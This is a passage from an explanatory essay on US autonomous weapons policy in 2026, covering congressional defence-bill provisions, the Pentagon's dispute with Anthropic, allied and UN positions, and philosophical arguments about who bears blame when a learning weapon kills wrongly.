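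Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, was more concerned. In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth on 12 June, he questioned whether the Pentagon could analyse the risks of new rules in 90 days (Senator Gallego's office, 2026). He warned that weaker safeguards could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. He also suggested that an opponent might deliberately trick a hastily fielded weapon into causing such an accident, so that the host country would restrict American bases or flights. This concern is realistic for air defences, because many stand on allied territory and react to signals that an opponent can imitate. Gallego asked for answers by 26 June. The week after he sent the letter, NOTUS reported that he had not received a reply.

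His objections apply to a revision that weakens testing or human judgment. A revision could instead speed up paperwork without changing either, or even close the gap for weapons that retrain themselves. Nobody outside the government can tell which it will be without seeing the text.

### Congress and the dispute with Anthropic

In June the Senate Armed Services Committee put much of the directive into its draft of the annual defence bill (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). A defence secretary can rewrite the directive, but could not rewrite these rules if they became law. The draft would keep the "appropriate levels of human judgment" standard and add "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". Weapons would need a way for operators to intervene, a fail-safe return to manual control, and records of the data and logic behind each choice of target.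 The Pentagon would have to collect reports of failures and near misses, and study whether AI erodes soldiers' skills. The draft would also forbid the use of AI to decide on a nuclear launch.

These requirements are more specific than the directive's, but the draft still does not define how much judgment is enough. It would also give more work to the Pentagon's independent test office, whose budget the administration had proposed to cut by two-thirds. Automatic missile defence would probably continue much as before, because the bill on which most of the committee's text is based exempts supervised interceptors and weapons that defend drones and vessels, according to PolicyRisk's summary.

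The Senate bill then stalled on 14 July, when a motion to begin debate won 50 votes to 46 but needed 60. The House passed its own version eight days later. Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) reported in mid-November that committee staff were negotiating a compromise and that both bills would expire on 3 January 2027. Democrats won both chambers in the November elections. Senator Jack Reed, who co-sponsored the proposal behind the Senate text, is in line to chair the committee, so the proposal's provisions could return even if this bill fails.

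The House version leaves more to the Pentagon, but it would require guidelines for AI that recommends or influences the use of force, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. The guidelines would cover planning software like that in the DASH experiments, which may fall outside a directive on weapons because it does not fire anything.

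Some of this interest in Congress followed a dispute between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered that suppliers accept "any lawful use" of their AI. In February Anthropic rejected contract changes that would have removed its restrictions on using its models for fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon then blacklisted the company as a supply chain risk, according to The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting 'most advanced AI' into military hands*. NSPM-11 later directed agencies to make sure no company can, without the government's approval, disable or materially alter an AI system that troops depend on.

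The government has a strong case against remote shutdown, because people could die if an air defence lost the company model it relied on during a raid. But a supplier may know that its model is too unreliable for certain jobs. A contract could forbid the company to switch off a model in service and still list the uses for which nobody has shown the model to be safe. That would not settle who decides if the Pentagon wants one of those uses anyway. Under a contract that allows "any lawful use", the limits come from the law and Pentagon policy, and the Pentagon can change its policy.

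### British, NATO and United Nations positions

British policy uses a similarly flexible standard. The Ministry of Defence's *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022) requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. This can mean live supervision or limits that people set beforehand. The British text is firmer than the American directive because it calls weapons without such involvement unacceptable. But it sets no minimum time for a decision, and a ship's captain who set limits and switched on automatic fire could satisfy either policy.

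NATO's 2021 AI strategy is more general. It calls for "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and clear human responsibility, in words close to the Pentagon's ethical principles. These principles cover every military use of AI, from missile defence to payroll, and do not specify when a weapon may fire by itself. Each member still makes its own rules for its weapons.

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The Secretary-General wanted a treaty by 2026 that would ban weapons operating without human control or oversight. Governments had not agreed on one by the summer of 2026, which Just Security attributes partly to disagreement about what counts as an autonomous weapon. The definition matters to navies because a broad one would include guns like Phalanx. The talks also work by consensus,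 so a single government can block a text. In December 2024 the General Assembly, which votes by majority, supported further consultations by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions. The expert group working on a text was due to report to a review conference in November 2026.

### Who can fairly take the blame

The philosopher Robert Sparrow asked in *Killer Robots* (2007) what would happen if an autonomous aircraft bombed enemy soldiers who had clearly surrendered. A human pilot who did this could face trial for a war crime. Sparrow argued that nobody could fairly take the pilot's place:

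1. People can fight a war justly only if someone can fairly answer for wrongful deaths.
2. When an autonomous weapon kills wrongly, the candidates are its designers, the commander who used it and the machine.
3. Blaming the designers is unfair, because a machine that learns and chooses for itself will do things they could not predict or control.
4. Blaming the commander is unfair, because the commander's orders did not determine which target the machine chose.
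5. Blaming the machine is pointless, because it cannot suffer and so nobody can punish it.
6. Using such a weapon is therefore wrong.

Sparrow had in mind machines far more independent than a gun that follows written rules. If Phalanx shot at an airliner because its engineers had set the speed limits badly, they could have foreseen the mistake, and blaming them might be fair. His argument is stronger for a learning system, whose makers may not know what it has learned.

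The usual reply is that commanders are responsible for the decision to deploy. A commander who fires inaccurate artillery near a village does not choose where each shell lands, but is still responsible for taking the risk. The directive likewise requires anyone who authorises, directs or operates an autonomous weapon to use appropriate care and obey the law of war. The Pentagon official who spoke to NOTUS placed responsibility with the operator and the chain of command, "not within the software itself". NSPM-11 also holds commanders accountable, but in a passage about free speech, surveillance and civil liberties, not mistaken shots.

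This reply works well if the commander knew the risk. Suppose testers reported one mistaken shot in 1,000, but the real figure in a crowded sky was one in 50 because they had tested the weapon over an empty desert. The commander can fairly be blamed for accepting the reported risk, but not for a risk 20 times higher. The testers, and the officials who accepted their report, would deserve more of the blame. Sparrow considers the candidates one at a time, while in practice several people may each be partly at fault. A government can also compensate victims without finding a guilty individual, though this would not satisfy someone who thinks a wrongful killing calls for punishment.

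Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist, worries less that nobody will be blamed than that the wrong person will be. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she compares operators to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver. The operator takes the blame for a failure, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing 228 people. Ice had blocked the speed sensors and the autopilot had disconnected. The pilots made serious mistakes, but they had only a few minutes to understand the problem, and automation had left them with little practice at flying by hand at that altitude.

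The two concerns are compatible, because an organisation may blame whoever was nearest the controls when nobody is clearly at fault. The Army board that recommended a reprimand for the Patriot tactical director in 2003 may have done something like this. To blame an operator fairly, investigators would have to show that the operator had a real chance to prevent the mistake. Someone checking six of 40 recommendations a minute usually would not have that chance. The records and incident reports in the Senate draft would help investigators determine whether the operator did.

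### When an algorithm did part of the design

When an algorithm does part of the design, it is harder to say who the designer was. Suppose the gun that retrains every night shoots down a friendly helicopter because its new version mistakes helicopters for large drones. No engineer wrote that rule, but engineers chose the training data and the score, someone decided which tests an update must pass, and an officer may have approved the update. If friendly helicopters land at the base every day and the tests left them out, these people could have foreseen the mistake and prevented it.

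Sparrow's problem remains for mistakes that nobody could reasonably have foreseen, but it is smaller than his argument suggests. People can foresee that a learning system will make some unexpected errors, even if they cannot predict which ones, so they are responsible for limiting the damage, for example by blocking automatic fire near the landing pad.

The Pentagon could also name one official who accepts responsibility for each version of a weapon's software. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that the Pentagon already holds developers fully accountable for the AI-written code they use. Holding one official responsible would be fair only if that person had enough time to study the test results and the power to reject an update. An officer who had to sign a new version every night would be another of Elish's crumple zones, taking the blame for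 failures they had little chance to prevent.

The directive calls for technology that the relevant personnel can audit and explain. The Sussex circuit would have trouble meeting that requirement because its maker could not fully explain why it worked, which is a good reason to keep such a part out of a weapon. A learned classifier is also hard to explain, but if the model is frozen, investigators can at least give it the same radar data again and see whether it repeats the mistake. A system with online learning may have changed since it fired. It would have to save a copy of itself and the data it received at each engagement, or nobody could establish whether the fault lay in the original design, in something it learned later or in the operator's response.
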